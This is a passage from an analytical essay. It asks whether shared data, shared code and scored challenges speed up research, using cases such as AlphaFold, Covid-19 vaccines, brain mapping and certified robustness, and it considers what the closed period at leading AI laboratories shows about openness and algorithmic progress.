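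He may be giving computing power too much credit, because AlphaFold also used new network designs, some adapted from work on images and language. DeepMind also had decades of public data to draw on. *Human brain mapping at the singularity* quotes David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, as calling the protein structure database "kind of a unique database in biology". CASP gave DeepMind, an outsider, a respected test on which to prove itself. So the data and the contest may have been necessary, though they were not enough.

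Donoho may himself offer the best explanation, in a passage about automating research. He expects computers to take a shared experiment, vary its settings, add steps before and after it and keep whatever scores best. He predicts only small gains from this, which would "mine out the value of each human-supplied idea". In CASP, researchers seem to have spent years getting what they could out of the available ideas before a new one came from another field.

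#### Vaccines and brain mapping

Donoho gives the development of Covid-19 vaccines as an example of accelerating science. Virologists published the virus's genetic sequence in mid-January 2020, and others had vaccine candidates soon afterwards. Within about a year, hundreds of millions of people had received vaccines, much sooner than the public had been told to expect. Donoho credits shared data and code. The researchers had no leaderboard, so they lacked one of the practices in his own table. But they had an obvious goal, an emergency and a technology that was ready to use, which may have served the same purpose as a challenge.

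Brain researchers also share data and software, but they lack an equally obvious goal. *Human brain mapping at the singularity* describes rapid growth in public brain scans and a steady stream of new contributors to free software, but says that scored challenges are less common. Some exist, such as a contest to predict the brain's response to natural images. For many other questions, nobody knows the right answer. For example, researchers who trace nerve fibres in scans often score their methods against results from dissection or injected tracers. Those results have errors of their own, so naming a winner may mislead the field.

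The article also reports that the neuroscientist Brian Wandell, one of the 16 who replied to Donoho, worries that a field devoted to shared datasets will neglect the hard work of making new measurements. This matters less for photographs, which people take anyway, than for the brain, where researchers may not yet have the instruments they need. Competing on existing scans would not supply those instruments.

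#### Slow progress within machine learning

The three practices don't seem to produce fast progress in every part of machine learning. Jessica Hullman, whose comments appear in *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms*, gives the example of certified robustness, which is a guarantee that small changes to an input, such as slightly altering some pixels, can't change a program's answer. In 2023 she saw a chart showing that the best results on standard datasets, including ImageNet and MNIST, had hardly improved in seven or eight years. Researchers in this area had public data and common scores, and presumably shared code as often as others in the field. This is a second-hand account of one chart, but it suggests that some problems stay hard even with these practices.

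People often cite robotics as a field held back by a lack of shared data. People have to operate physical machines to collect it, and data from one robot may not suit another with a different arm or camera. But robotics researchers also face slow trials, breakages and expensive equipment. If robots improved more slowly than image recognition, the shortage of shared data would be only one of several explanations.

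#### What the cases have in common

| Field | Shared data | Shared code | Scored tests | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2010–2017 | Yes | In a minority of papers at first | Yes | Error fell from 28.2% to 2.3% |
| Protein structures, from 1994 | Yes | Yes, by Donoho's account | Yes | Gradual until AlphaFold |
| Film ratings (Netflix Prize), 2006–2009 | Yes | No | Yes | 10% lower error within three years |
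| Faces, fingerprints and voices, from the 1980s | Yes | Often not | Yes | Human level after decades |
| Covid-19 vaccines, 2020 | Yes | Yes | No | In use within about a year |
| Brain mapping | Yes | Yes | Rarely | No common score to judge by |
| Certified robustness, to 2023 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Little in seven or eight years |

The table gives little evidence that the practices work only together. Netflix Prize contestants reached their target without sharing code, and image recognition began to improve quickly when only a minority of papers came with code. Research on proteins and on certified robustness progressed slowly even with all three practices.

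The table can't show whether the practices' effects simply add up or whether each practice makes the others more effective. It has only seven cases, too few to cover the eight possible combinations of three practices, or the 32 combinations when large datasets and fast processors are included. The cases aren't a random sample either, and Donoho uses five of them as illustrations. There is also no common unit for comparing a lower error rate with a faster vaccine.

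The kind of problem may matter more than any practice. A commenter on *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* credits the success of machine learning to computing power, larger datasets and "the nature of the problems themselves". Organisers can run a challenge only when they can score the answers easily, as with labelled photographs. A program can use the same scores to improve, so machine learning may do well on such problems even without a challenge. Fields with challenges would then advance faster than fields without them, even if the challenges contributed nothing.

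Donoho replied that contests have brought progress over several decades without enormous increases in scale. This answers the point about computing power well, but not the point about the problems, because those contests also used tasks that are easy to score.

Following fields as they change would be more informative. Donoho names several that have recently started running challenges, including computational biology and the study of molecules by nuclear magnetic resonance. If the practices are complements, challenges should speed up a field more when its researchers already share data and code. But funders may choose promising fields for new challenges, so a study would need to account for how fast each field was progressing before its challenges began.

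### After the leading laboratories closed

Machine learning also allows a comparison over time, because its leading companies gave up some of these practices. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or training data. Donoho wrote later that year that the large companies, except Meta, often shared neither data nor models, so outsiders couldn't reproduce their work. The share of conference papers with public code has since begun to fall. Few newcomers could afford to train a leading model.

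Donoho expected the companies' advantage to be temporary. He predicted that they could not increase the cost of training by another factor of 100 or 1,000, and that open researchers would narrow the gap in the meantime. He quoted a leaked memo in which an employee of one large company wrote "we have no moat". He also expected the move to open practices to be "a one-way transition", because researchers would always want to share and now had the tools to do it.

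It is too early to judge the prediction about cost. If training compute grew fivefold a year, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, it grew about 125-fold in the three years after the prediction. Spending on hardware has grown only about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by about 16 in three years and 100 in five.

The prediction that openness was irreversible looks weaker. One reader of *Frictionless reproducibility; methods as proto-algorithms* called it naive, arguing that people can gain wealth and power by keeping advances secret. Another replied that private companies had built much of the infrastructure for sharing. Both are right, since a company may share tools so that people will use them and hide a training method to stay ahead. A commenter on *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* adds that even public contests can hide a lot. Some Kaggle contests replace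 every variable name with a label such as "Var1", so contestants can improve a score without learning what the data describe.

#### Has progress slowed?

There is no clear sign that progress in AI slowed after 2022, as it should have if it depended on open exchange among the leading laboratories. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved 2.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, when those laboratories still published most of their methods. In a later study that included newer models, they estimated a sixfold improvement a year, but that estimate is so uncertain that it is consistent with either a severe slowdown or a large acceleration.

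Rising benchmark scores can't settle the matter either, because faster growth in compute could hide a slowdown in ideas. Suppose capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency. If compute used to grow 4.2-fold a year and efficiency 2.8-fold, their product grew about 11.8-fold. Once compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency has to improve only 2.35-fold to keep the same pace. Algorithmic progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, could then slow by about a sixth without slowing the rise in scores.

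Progress might also slow only after a delay. A company that stopped publishing in 2023 could continue for years to use ideas that others had already published.

#### How far open-weight models lag behind

The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is another sign of how much secrecy matters. OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the details of its training secret. About four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which had similar scores on mathematics in DeepSeek's own tests. This comparison covers only one kind of ability, and the lag on a few published tests may understate the gap in other work.

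By Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent about 35 times as much per year on research compute as MiniMax. The total cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls 3- to 9-fold a year, so by a rough calculation, a company with MiniMax's budget could afford to repeat OpenAI's results about one and a half to three years later. If methods never spread and the smaller company found none of its own, it would have to wait for chips to get cheaper. The cost of computing on them falls 1.5-fold a year, so the same calculation gives a wait of nearly nine years.

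A lag of months therefore suggests that knowledge still leaves the closed laboratories, or that followers save a great deal through distillation and by skipping the leaders' failed experiments. The lag does not show whether the closed laboratories still need open research, which depends on what they take from it.

#### Do closed laboratories still depend on open research?

The companies may have needed open research only until they were large enough to do without it. OpenAI already pays for a great many experiments of its own, and the efficiency of GPT-5 suggests that a closed company can keep finding better methods.

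Closed companies have stopped sharing their own research, but they can still read every public paper, download every open-weight model and hire people who know how their rivals work. METR attributes just over half of the speed-up in the race to train a small language model to borrowed ideas. If closed companies borrow at a similar rate, their progress still depends heavily on what others share openly.

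The companies can also continue all three practices internally. Employees can share datasets, rerun one another's experiments and compete on internal tests, without the delays of writing papers. In that case, the companies have only reduced the number of people who share. The closed period is then weak evidence about whether the practices matter, though it does suggest that a few large groups may be enough to get much of the benefit. Donoho would probably disagree that a few groups are enough, since he attributes much of the speed of progress to a worldwide community.

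The companies' own records could show which explanation is better. For each new model, a company could list the changes that made training more efficient, how much compute each change saved, and whether the idea came from a public paper, a new employee or the company's own experiments. The company still depended on open research if most of the savings came from outside ideas, but not if the share from outside fell year after year while efficiency kept improving at the same rate.

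Outsiders could try something similar by topic, because companies stopped publishing on some parts of training earlier than on others. If open exchange still matters, efficiency gains should have slowed more in the parts that went secret first. But companies probably hide their most promising work, which would make secrecy look less harmful than it is.
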